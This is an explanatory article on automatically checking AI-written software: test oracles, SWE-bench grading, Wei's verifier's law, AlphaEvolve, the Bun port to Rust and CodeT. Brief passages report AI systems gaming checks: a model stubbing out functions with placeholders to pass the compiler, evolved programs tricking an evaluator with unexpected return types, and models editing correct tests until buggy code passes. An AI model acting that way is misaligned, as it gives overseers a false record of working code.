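# Automatic checking of AI-written software: tests, scores and human review

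## What does it mean to check a program automatically?

Checking a program automatically means using another program to decide whether it does what it should. Programmers have done this for decades by writing tests, which are code that runs the main program and reports an error when a result is wrong. Language models can now write several versions of a change in less time than a person needs to read one, so many systems also use automatic checks to filter the versions, and a person sees only those that pass. How far people can rely on the outcome depends on what the filter measures and how often it is wrong.

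### From bug report to merged change

Sympy is an open-source Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its `kernS` function turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` made `kernS` crash, because the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the report as an example of a clear one.

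Suppose the library's maintainers give the report to an agent, a language model that works in steps and uses tools, in this case to read, edit and run code. The software around the model, called a scaffold, provides those tools, runs the model's attempts and selects what to keep. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, divides the work into five phases: preparing the project's code for the model, locating the fault, repairing it, validating the repair and selecting what to submit.

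The scaffold in *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) runs through these phases in a fixed order, which makes it easy to follow. The model first narrows the search from files to functions to the lines that need editing. It then writes several candidate patches, which are sets of changes to existing code. Next, the model writes short test scripts meant to trigger the reported bug, and the scaffold runs them on the unrepaired code to check that they do. For `kernS`, such a script would call the function with the offending text. Finally, the scaffold runs the best script and the project's existing tests on the candidates, ranks the candidates and submits the top one. Other systems let the model choose the order of steps. The model behind OpenAI's Codex agent learned in training to run tests repeatedly until they pass, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*.

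The surviving candidate becomes a pull request, a patch submitted to a project for review and merging. GitHub, which hosts many projects' code, sells an agent that takes a problem assigned by a person, opens a pull request, writes the code, runs the tests, asks for a review and revises in response to comments. Its pull requests start as drafts. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, a human other than the developer who requested the change must approve each one before it can be merged. Once approved and merged, the patch reaches users with the next release.

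### What a test consists of

Most of the machine's share of this work consists of running tests. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, break a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output it produces, and something that decides whether the output is correct. Their running example is a function that should return true when a year is a leap year. Years that divide by 4 are leap years, except those that divide by 100, unless they also divide by 400. Here is a careless first version in Python, with two tests below it (`%` gives the remainder of a division):

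```
def isLeapYear(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert isLeapYear(2024) == True
assert isLeapYear(1900) == False
```

Each `assert` line runs the function on an input and compares the result with the expected output. The first test passes. The second fails. The function returns true because 1900 is divisible by 4, but the expected answer is false. The programmer now knows the code is wrong and has an input that reproduces the error.

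Programmers name tests by size and by purpose, so one test can have more than one name. A unit test exercises one small piece of a program, usually a single function, on its own. A regression test checks that existing behaviour still works after a change. A reproduction test fails while a reported bug is present and passes after the fix. When sympy's developers repaired the function `kernS`, they added a one-line test asserting that it returns the expression 2x/(x−1) when given the text from the bug report. That test is a unit test by size. It was a reproduction test on the day of the repair and has been a regression test since.

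### The oracle problem

Running `isLeapYear(1900)` takes almost no effort, but knowing that the answer should be false requires a fact from outside the program. Whatever supplies that fact is called a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a mid-2010s survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. By the time of the survey, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but none of that work established what a program should do with those inputs. Most testers in industry have no formal description of correct behaviour. When no automatic oracle is available, a person has to look at the output and judge whether it is correct.

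Mughal and Bilal classify the sources of expected answers by what someone would cite to defend a verdict. For the year 1900, that might be the written calendar rule, a separately developed calendar program that gives the same answer, an earlier version of the function, a person who knows, or only what a language model learned in training. A test can even take its expected answer from the code it is testing. For example, someone could run the careless version above on 1900, get true, and write a test that expects true. The test passes until somebody fixes the bug, and then it fails. Such a test detects later changes but not faults that were already there.

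Some oracles can work without knowing the correct output. A check for crashes is one example, because a crash is wrong whatever the output should have been. However, such a check catches little else. A patch to `kernS` that suppressed the error and returned zero would pass a crash check but fail the developers' one-line test.

Two tests with identical text may therefore deserve different degrees of trust if one copies a specification and the other copies a model's guess. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models, and just over half describe oracles that reach a verdict without a specification. Their ranking of sources by trustworthiness is a conceptual argument; they did not measure error rates. There is not always one right answer, either. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that software engineering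 is partly a social process, in which engineers may have different ideas of the expected behaviour.

### Kinds of verifier

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate program, and tests are one kind. Some kinds give much stronger evidence than others that a program they accept is correct.

A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker, often part of the compiler, confirms that the program uses each kind of value only where it belongs, so that it never divides a date by a name, for example. A program that passes these checks is well formed and free of the errors those rules exclude, but its answers can still be wrong. For example, a version of `isLeapYear` that returns true for every year would pass any type checker.

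Passing a test suite means that the program's outputs met the tests' own criteria for the inputs tried, in the environment where the tests ran.

A scoring program returns a number instead of a yes or no. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives an example from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions and keeps improving on the ones that score well. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size, and the scorer can confirm that the eleven fit and measure the outer one. A good score guarantees only that the candidate did well on the quantity computed, which is enough for the hexagon problem but seldom for software. A patch meant to speed up a program, for example, has to pass correctness tests as well as be measurably faster.

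A language model can also judge a candidate program by reading it and giving an opinion. This needs no oracle prepared in advance and can consider matters that no test covers, but the model's acceptance doesn't guarantee that the program is correct. Jiang and colleagues note that such a judge compares the meaning of a patch with the bug report, and that its verdict is subject to the model's limitations. Mughal and Bilal point out that the term "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced, but not whether the judge is applying a specification, a person's criteria or its own recollection.

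A proof checker gives the strongest assurance of the five. Someone specifies in formal logic what the program should do, a person or a model writes a proof that the code does it, and the checker verifies every step. Acceptance guarantees that the code meets the specification for every input the specification covers. But few software projects have a formal specification, and one that exists may not capture what people wanted, which is the oracle problem again.

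### Why passing tests leaves room for bugs

Unlike tests, a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. One failing test shows that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none means accounting for every input it could receive. The careless `isLeapYear` failed on 1900. Suppose a programmer, or a model, repairs it by returning true for every year divisible by 4 except 1900. Both tests now pass, and further tests on 2000 and 2023 would pass too. The function is still wrong for 1800 and 2100, and tests on other years would not reveal this, however many passed.

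Testing a program on every input is rarely possible. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> pairs of inputs, about 18 million billion. His university's machine took tens of microseconds per multiplication, so testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would only ever perform a negligible share of these multiplications, but its users needed all of them to be correct because nobody could know in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He argued for reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

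The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* finds an exception to the maxim in Dijkstra's own text. A function with a finite set of inputs is provably correct if it passes on all of them. For example, a function that takes two true-or-false values has four possible inputs, so four tests can prove it correct. Few functions in real software are that small, and programs contain many functions. Dijkstra reckoned that if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is something like p<sup>N</sup>. For a hundred parts, each with a 99% chance of being correct, that is about 37%.

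### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier that accepts or rejects programs can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong candidate that passes, like the `isLeapYear` with its special case for 1900. A false rejection is a correct candidate that fails, for example when a test requires the exact wording of an error message that wasn't in the bug report.

| | The candidate is correct | The candidate is wrong |
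|---|---|---|
| **The verifier accepts it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance: the software's users pay, unless a reviewer notices |
| **The verifier rejects it** | False rejection: the budget for attempts pays | Correct rejection |

Barr and colleagues formally define soundness and completeness by comparing the oracle in use, D, with an imaginary oracle, G, that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D accepts implies G accepts), and complete if it accepts everything correct (G accepts implies D accepts). An oracle cannot in general have both properties. Either one alone is trivial to get with a useless oracle, since one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

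After a false rejection, the scaffold can prompt the model for another patch, which takes more computing time but may still produce a good one. If the test is so narrow that it rejects every reasonable repair, the scaffold uses up its whole budget and the bug remains. A false acceptance triggers no second attempt, so the wrong patch goes to the reviewer with a record of passed tests. If the reviewer also misses the fault, a user may be the first to find it.

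### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Much of the research on coding agents measures success with the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, whose grading combines most of the pieces above. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported problem and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each repair and discarded any case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Some tests rejected valid repairs, and some problem descriptions were too vague to work from, so OpenAI later had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. It published 500 of those that passed, including the `kernS` report, as SWE-bench Verified.

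For each task the agent receives the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It edits the code, and the benchmark's software then runs two groups of tests on the result:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' original repair and passed after it. They play the part of reproduction tests, and for `kernS` the developers' one-line assertion does this job.
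- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the original repair. They are regression tests, there to catch a patch that breaks something else. In the original SWE-bench the median task had 51 tests of this sort.

The patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. The grading tests are called held-out tests because the agent never sees them. Any tests the agent writes and runs itself don't count toward the grade.

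The oracle here is the judgement of the developers who first fixed the bug, as far as they recorded it in tests. No person reads the patch. In older research on automatic program repair, people commonly inspected each patch that passed, comparing it with the developers' own fix or with the intended behaviour, and reported separately how many were correct. Jiang and colleagues consider routine inspection impractical for benchmarks with hundreds of tasks, and 76.4% of the papers in their survey report the share of tasks resolved.

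## Why is a task with a computable score easier to automate?

A task with a computable score is easier to automate because no one has to judge each attempt before the next one starts. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses a program to grade every patch, so it can grade thousands without anyone reading them. Once a program can score an attempt, a scaffold can prompt the model for another, score that too and keep the better one. A training procedure can also use the scores to improve the model.

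### Search and training

Search is the simpler of the two. The scaffold prompts the model for a candidate, runs the verifier on it, keeps it if it scores better than the best so far, and repeats until the budget runs out. This can work even when the model is unreliable. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of making a routine faster, the chance that 500 attempts include at least one improvement is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. The verifier has to detect the improvement, though, so its mistakes limit what the extra attempts can gain.

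Nobody would read 500 patches to find about five good ones. If a check takes five seconds, a hundred machines can run 72,000 checks in an hour, whereas a reviewer who spends half an hour on each patch gets through 16 in a working day. The software researcher Martin Monperrus concludes from this difference in speed that people should not be the ones who check what AI produces. His argument is sound, but it assumes that a good enough automatic check exists.

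Training uses the same scores to change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which search leaves unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at many tasks, the verifier scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model then starts the next task from a better position. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that, of two systems for mathematical discovery, AlphaEvolve only searches, while TTT-Discover also adjusts the model's weights to the problem at hand.

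Training also needs attempts that score differently. If a model fails a test on every attempt, the training procedure cannot use the scores to favour one attempt over another. A score that rises gradually as attempts improve, or a set of tasks of mixed difficulty, avoids this.

### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the argument into what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. The word "law" is generous, since he offers a rule of thumb with no units or measurements, but he does spell out what makes a task verifiable:

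1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. **Fast to verify.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scalable to verify.** Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. **Low noise.** The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. **Continuous reward.** The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

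Programming tasks differ a great deal on these properties, as four examples illustrate.

| | Speeding up a routine | Fixing a bug that has a reproduction test | Designing an interface | Choosing a system's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective truth** | Yes: same outputs, less time | Mostly: the bug goes away and nothing else breaks | No: users want different things | Partly: engineers weigh cost, speed and ease of change differently |
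| **Fast** | Usually | Seconds to minutes | No: people have to try it | No: some consequences take years to appear |
| **Scalable** | Yes | Yes | Only with many people to try it | No: somebody would have to build each version |
| **Low noise** | Yes, with repeated timings and thorough tests | As far as the tests go | Weak: clicks and ratings are rough guides | Weak |
| **Continuous** | Yes, by running time | No: pass or fail | Roughly, by preference | Rarely |

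The bug fix lacks a continuous score, which affects search more than training. A patch that nearly works and a patch that is nonsense both fail, so the scaffold can't use the result to choose which one to build on. Training can avoid this problem because, as Wei points out, averaging pass-or-fail results over many bugs gives a number that rises gradually.

A task's place in the table can change. Wei observes that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. Reading a stranger's code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but anyone with a thorough set of test cases can check a new solution quickly. The main effort goes into writing the tests once, before the first attempt, rather than into judging each attempt.

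### How AlphaEvolve searches

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present it as a coding agent for open scientific problems and for improving computing infrastructure. A user supplies instructions, a starting program (often a naive one) and an evaluator, which is the program that does the scoring. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a related system, sets out the cycle that follows:

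1. A database stores the programs tried so far, each with its score.
2. The scaffold picks one program to improve, called the parent. It builds a prompt from the parent, some other earlier programs, their scores and the user's description of the task.
3. A model replies with its reasoning and a set of edits, each of which gives a passage to find and the text to replace it with. The scaffold applies the edits to the parent to make a new program, the child.
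4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
5. The child goes into the database with its score. When the database is full, the scaffold deletes some programs, considering both their scores and how much they differ from the rest.

The last step deliberately keeps some weaker programs, because the best program so far may stop improving and a different approach may later overtake it. Google DeepMind (2025) also added variety by using its fast Gemini Flash model to produce many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro to produce better ones.

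In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an answer to a mathematical problem, rather than programs that state one directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but the program it produces can search millions of possibilities with little compute.

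AlphaEvolve's early results on problems of this type were strong. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, it matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. In one case, it raised from 592 to 593 the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Google also used it on its own systems, where Weights & Biases' *Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve automates code discovery and breaks new math records* reports a 0.7% efficiency gain in data centre scheduling and a 23% speedup of a matrix multiplication routine used by Gemini.

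Georgiev and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. On one of the easier problems, a cheap model beat the published record at a cost of a few dollars. The system sometimes struggled when the score didn't rise smoothly towards a good solution.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) credited the system with work on chip design, DNA sequencing and power grids. In Google's Spanner database, for example, it cut the amount of data written to storage per unit of data users asked to write by 20%. The account lists successes but doesn't count failures, so it doesn't show how often such projects work. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve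 on Google Cloud* (2025).

### How much the search method matters

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether evolutionary search explains these results by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model with a random selection of those that ran successfully to produce another batch. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems.

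Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. The authors could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts may be partly due to luck. Other systems have also caught up with AlphaEvolve on some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

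Changing what the methods searched over had a larger effect. For one problem, where lower numbers are better, the previous record was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem themselves to make it easier to optimise and cover a wider class of functions. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget, a further gain about twenty times the size of the first. This supports Wei's argument better than a list of records does, because the problem changed while the methods and budget stayed the same.

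### How to build a score

A scoring function usually has two parts: a gate that rejects invalid candidates, and a quantity to measure on the rest. One of the nine problems asks for 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, with no overlaps and with the sum of the radii as large as possible. A simple scorer in Python could look like this, where each circle consists of the coordinates of its centre and its radius:

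```
from math import hypot

def score(circles):
    if len(circles) != 26:
        return 0
    for i, (x, y, r) in enumerate(circles):
        if r < 0 or min(x, y) < r or max(x, y) > 1 - r:
            return 0    # the circle sticks out of the square
        for (u, v, s) in circles[:i]:
            if hypot(x - u, y - v) < r + s:
                return 0    # two circles overlap
    return sum(r for (x, y, r) in circles)
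```

The last line is the measurement, and everything before it is the gate. The best known value of the measurement is about 2.635. Even a gate this short is easy to get wrong. For example, if the author forgot to check the number of circles, a search could raise the score by adding more.

If the task were to speed up a routine, the gate would run the project's tests and compare the old and new outputs on many inputs, and the measurement would be the running time. The gate has to come first because a function that does nothing would score well on running time. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same arrangement for computation on encrypted data using Google's AI chips. The system compiles and scores each program, and puts only correct programs with top scores back into the database.

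A drawback of a strict check is that every invalid candidate gets zero, however close it came to being valid. One alternative is to subtract a penalty. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a network of 50 points that should have as many connections as possible but no loops of three or four points. The score is the number of connections minus a penalty for each forbidden loop, so a search can start from an invalid network and repair it gradually. If the penalty is too small, though, a network full of forbidden loops may get the highest score, so the final answer still has to pass a strict check.

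Measurements can also be noisy. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that automatically design scaffolds for answering questions from a mathematics competition. A language model's answers vary, so a scaffold's score changes from run to run, and the highest score among many scaffolds is probably due in part to luck. When they evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, accuracy was lower than it had been during the search. All of the scaffolds did worse than a simple hand-designed one that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. Running each candidate more times reduces the problem but uses up the budget faster.

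A good score may not carry over to data that the search never used. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. They would run a small search, work out why results on held-out measurements lagged behind the score being optimised, and then run a larger search. The final programs still improved less on the test data than their scores had suggested. Some candidates also raise a score without doing the task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) mentions programs that tricked the evaluator by returning an unexpected type of value.

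### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Circle packings are small, self-contained problems, but a much larger job also had a ready check. In 2026, Jarred Sumner used a language model to translate all of Bun, a program for running, testing and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner had written the first version in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. Many of Bun's crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it or released it twice. The Rust compiler rejects most code of that kind.

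Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it into Rust. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, supervising about 50 automated workflows that ran up to 64 copies of the model at once. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

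Before the main run, Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. The model then translated all the files, but none of the code worked yet. The first check was the compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors, and the workflows divided these among the copies of the model. At one point the model got functions to compile by replacing their contents with placeholders, so Sumner had to tighten the instructions.

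Once the code compiled, it was tested with Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. The suite makes more than a million comparisons between actual and expected results on each operating system for which Sumner gives figures. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

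In addition to the tests, two more copies of the model reviewed each change, seeing only the change and starting from the assumption that it was wrong. They caught some serious memory errors in code that had compiled. Sumner also read much of the code, but he spent most of his time watching the workflows. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

The port from Zig to Rust still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from an assertion that also added a file to a list. The Zig assertion ran in every build of the program, but the Rust version, which looked the same, runs only in debug builds. The released program therefore stopped adding the file, and pages no longer refreshed properly for some users.

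This is Sumner's own account, and Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and sells the model he used. A count of known regressions also leaves out the unknown ones. One claim, that the port is in wide use, has outside support from Willison (2026), who inspected Anthropic's Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

A port is unusually well suited to automatic checking because the old program's behavior shows almost everything the new one should do. Bun also had tests that its developers had been writing since 2021. Few tasks come with such a thorough reference for correct behavior. A new feature, for example, has no earlier version to compare it with.

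### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

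The speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speedup of real training. Comparing models is more informative, since they all start from the same code.

Anthropic's overall pace of work has risen far less. In March 2026, it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

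Some gap of this kind would be expected even if AI handled every scored task superbly. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, gives the overall speedup when a share p of the work becomes s times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work became 52 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the whole would be only about 1.96 times faster. If 90% of the work sped up that much, the whole would be about 8.5 times faster. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

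The contrast is consistent with the idea that tasks without a score hold back the rest, but it can't prove it. The 52 measures how fast a piece of code runs, while the 4 is people's estimate of their own output, so their ratio is meaningless. Waiting for computing time could also slow research, which has little to do with whether the results can be scored. The two figures do show that the first can't be used to predict the second.

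### When checking is harder than solving

Verifier's law is about tasks that are easy to check, so it would matter less if few important tasks were. The belief that most important tasks are easy to check is appealing partly because of an idea from computer science, but that idea doesn't support it. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are very hard to solve, which would make checking easier than solving. But NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so this isn't evidence about how easy other problems are to check.

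Some tasks are harder to check than to do. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, but no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

In practice, a customer doesn't need a check that works for every program. Someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a simpler one. This works as long as the programs that look right are right. It works less well when whoever writes the program is also trying to get it past the check, because searching for programs that pass can turn up the cases the check overlooks.

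A scorer can examine all of a circle packing because it is a single object. A program is harder to score because it must be correct for every input, and a test suite only samples those inputs, as the `isLeapYear` examples illustrated. AlphaEvolve's users face the same problem when they ask for a general formula instead of a single answer. The evaluator scores the formula on a range of sizes, so a perfect score doesn't show that it works for other sizes. For one such problem, Georgiev and colleagues passed AlphaEvolve's construction to a second AI system, which proved that it always works, and to a third, which put the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify.

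Dijkstra's point about bugs also applies to security, because a successful attack proves that a program has a weakness, but no number of failed attacks proves that it has none.

### Costly checks and missing standards

Something can be hard to check for at least two reasons. The first is that evidence can be slow to collect. Wei mentions the claim that a new diet is healthy. People broadly agree on what would count as evidence, but collecting it would take years. More money, more participants or a better early indicator would help. The second is that people can disagree about the standard. Users and designers disagree about what makes a good interface, so faster measurement wouldn't settle whether the one in the table above is good. Part of the work is choosing a standard for a program to apply.

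*Benchmarking Real Work* makes a similar distinction. It calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but the result is hard to check. A difficult check slows search and training, but each result still provides information. Without an agreed standard, optimising a number mostly produces more of whatever the person who chose the number valued.

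A task that can't be scored at the start can sometimes be scored once its outcome is known. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of moments where the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20%. These scores relied on a model's judgment and were available only after the session was over.

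For many questions of research judgement, waiting to see the outcome takes too long. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that peer review is often unable to determine how much a research idea will matter, and that this becomes clear only over time, from the idea's effect on the world.

### Is a website easy to check?

Wei's software example is a site like Instagram. He says a team of engineers needs years to write the code, but any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. A layperson can check the visible features, for example by posting a photo and finding it in the feed, but can't see whether a stranger could read their private messages or whether the site would survive a sudden rush of visitors.

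In the last Zig version of Bun, running one of the build commands from inside a program leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time. Anyone who tried the command once would have got the right output and missed the leak. After 2,000 builds, the program was using 6,745 megabytes, compared with 609 in the Rust version. A server that ran a build for every request would eventually have run out of memory. An automatic test can easily catch this fault, but only if someone thinks to make it repeat the command thousands of times and measure the memory.

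Upkeep is even harder to check. A visitor to the site can't see how the code is organised, so they can't judge whether another engineer could safely change it next year. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than Wei's, that a layperson can quickly check the site's visible behaviour in ordinary use. Most of the years of engineering go into aspects of the site that this check doesn't cover.

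### Solved benchmarks as evidence

As further evidence, Wei writes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which undermines this evidence. If researchers only build benchmarks that are easy to check, the solved ones will all be easy to check, whether or not that made them solvable. A proper test would compare AI's progress on tasks that people find equally difficult but that differ in how easy they are to verify.

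Progress on tasks without a computable score is hard to measure. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that most people judge it from their daily use of the models. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks, and that long software projects contain more of them. If so, a rising benchmark score overstates how much of the work in long software projects AI can do.

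A task can also be easy to check but hard to automate. Anyone with a computer can check the proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them together, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find those factors. A wrong guess provides no information about how to make a better one, so the task lacks the fifth of Wei's properties, though it has the first four. His prediction allows for such cases by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve", but this also makes it hard to refute, because an unsolved task might be impossible.

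The way search and reinforcement learning work is a stronger reason than history to think that a computable score makes a task easier to automate. Both methods need a score, and a better score has been shown to help them. But the usual benchmarks are a poor guide to how much software work can be scored. SWE-bench, for example, required every task to come with a test that could confirm the repair. It kept only about 2.5% of the pull requests its builders collected, though they dropped the others for several reasons, not just missing tests.

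## Can a model write the tests for its own code?

Many bug reports and feature requests arrive without a test. A scaffold can have the model write one, but a model that misreads the task can put the same misreading into both the code and the test. Suppose the task is to write `isLeapYear`, and the model's version returns true for every year divisible by 4. When the scaffold then prompts it for tests, the model may well write one that expects true for 1900, which was not a leap year. The test passes and the scaffold records a success. A programmer who knew the calendar rule would have written a test that expects false for 1900, and the code would have failed it.

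Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how many faults such tests miss. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each of a large set of Python exercises. For each exercise, they kept the faulty solution whose fault was hardest to expose. The models then wrote tests. A test counted as catching a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct reference program.

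Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. Showing the models the code lowered the detection rate for all five, by between 9 and 18 percentage points. Once the code was in the prompt, adding the task description raised the rate by only about 2 points. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or to question their own tests, didn't close the gap.

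Writing the tests separately therefore improves them with little extra effort, but even those tests missed three-quarters of the faults. The selected faults were hard to catch, so the share missed would be lower in ordinary work. A fresh conversation removes only the influence of the faulty code, so a model that never learned the rule about century years will get 1900 wrong again.

### What the code does and what it should do

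A test whose expected output comes from running the code can't reveal a fault that is already there, as with the test that recorded the wrong answer for 1900. Such tests are useful before reorganising a program that works, but the expected output for testing new code has to come from the task description. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) calls using code to supply its own expected output a "circularity of error".

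A scaffold can also accidentally turn a test based on the description into one that just records what the code does. Some test-writing tools run each new test and have the model revise it if it fails. When the code is wrong, a correct test fails, and the model may edit the test until the buggy code passes. Konstantinou and colleagues avoided this by letting the models repair only tests that didn't compile.

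### How CodeT chooses a solution

Even when any single test may be wrong, agreement among many tests and many solutions can be informative. CodeT, a method from Microsoft, relies on this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, usually 100.
2. The same model writes many tests. The prompt contains the problem with an empty function body and ends with the word `assert`, so the model continues with an input and an expected output. This produces up to 500 tests per problem.
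3. The scaffold runs every solution on every test.
4. It groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It scores each group by multiplying the number of solutions in it by the number of tests they pass, and submits any solution from the group with the highest score.

In this invented example, the model has written five versions of `isLeapYear` and five tests. Three versions are correct, and the other two leave out the exception for years divisible by 400.

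| Test | Three correct solutions | Two solutions without the 400-year exception |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 is a leap year | Pass | Pass |
| 1900 is not | Pass | Pass |
| 2000 is a leap year | Pass | Fail |
| 2400 is a leap year | Pass | Fail |
| 2023 is a leap year (a mistake) | Fail | Fail |
| **Score** | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

CodeT submits a correct solution. The mistaken test does no harm because no solution passes it.

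Now suppose the model writes ten solutions. Six return true for every fourth year, and four are correct. Its five tests follow the same every-fourth-year rule, treating 1996, 2024, 1900 and 2100 as leap years and 2023 as a common year. The six wrong solutions pass all five tests and score 6 × 5 = 30. The four correct ones fail on 1900 and 2100 and score 4 × 3 = 12, so CodeT submits a wrong solution. With these tests, the correct solutions would outscore the six wrong ones only if there were more than ten of them.

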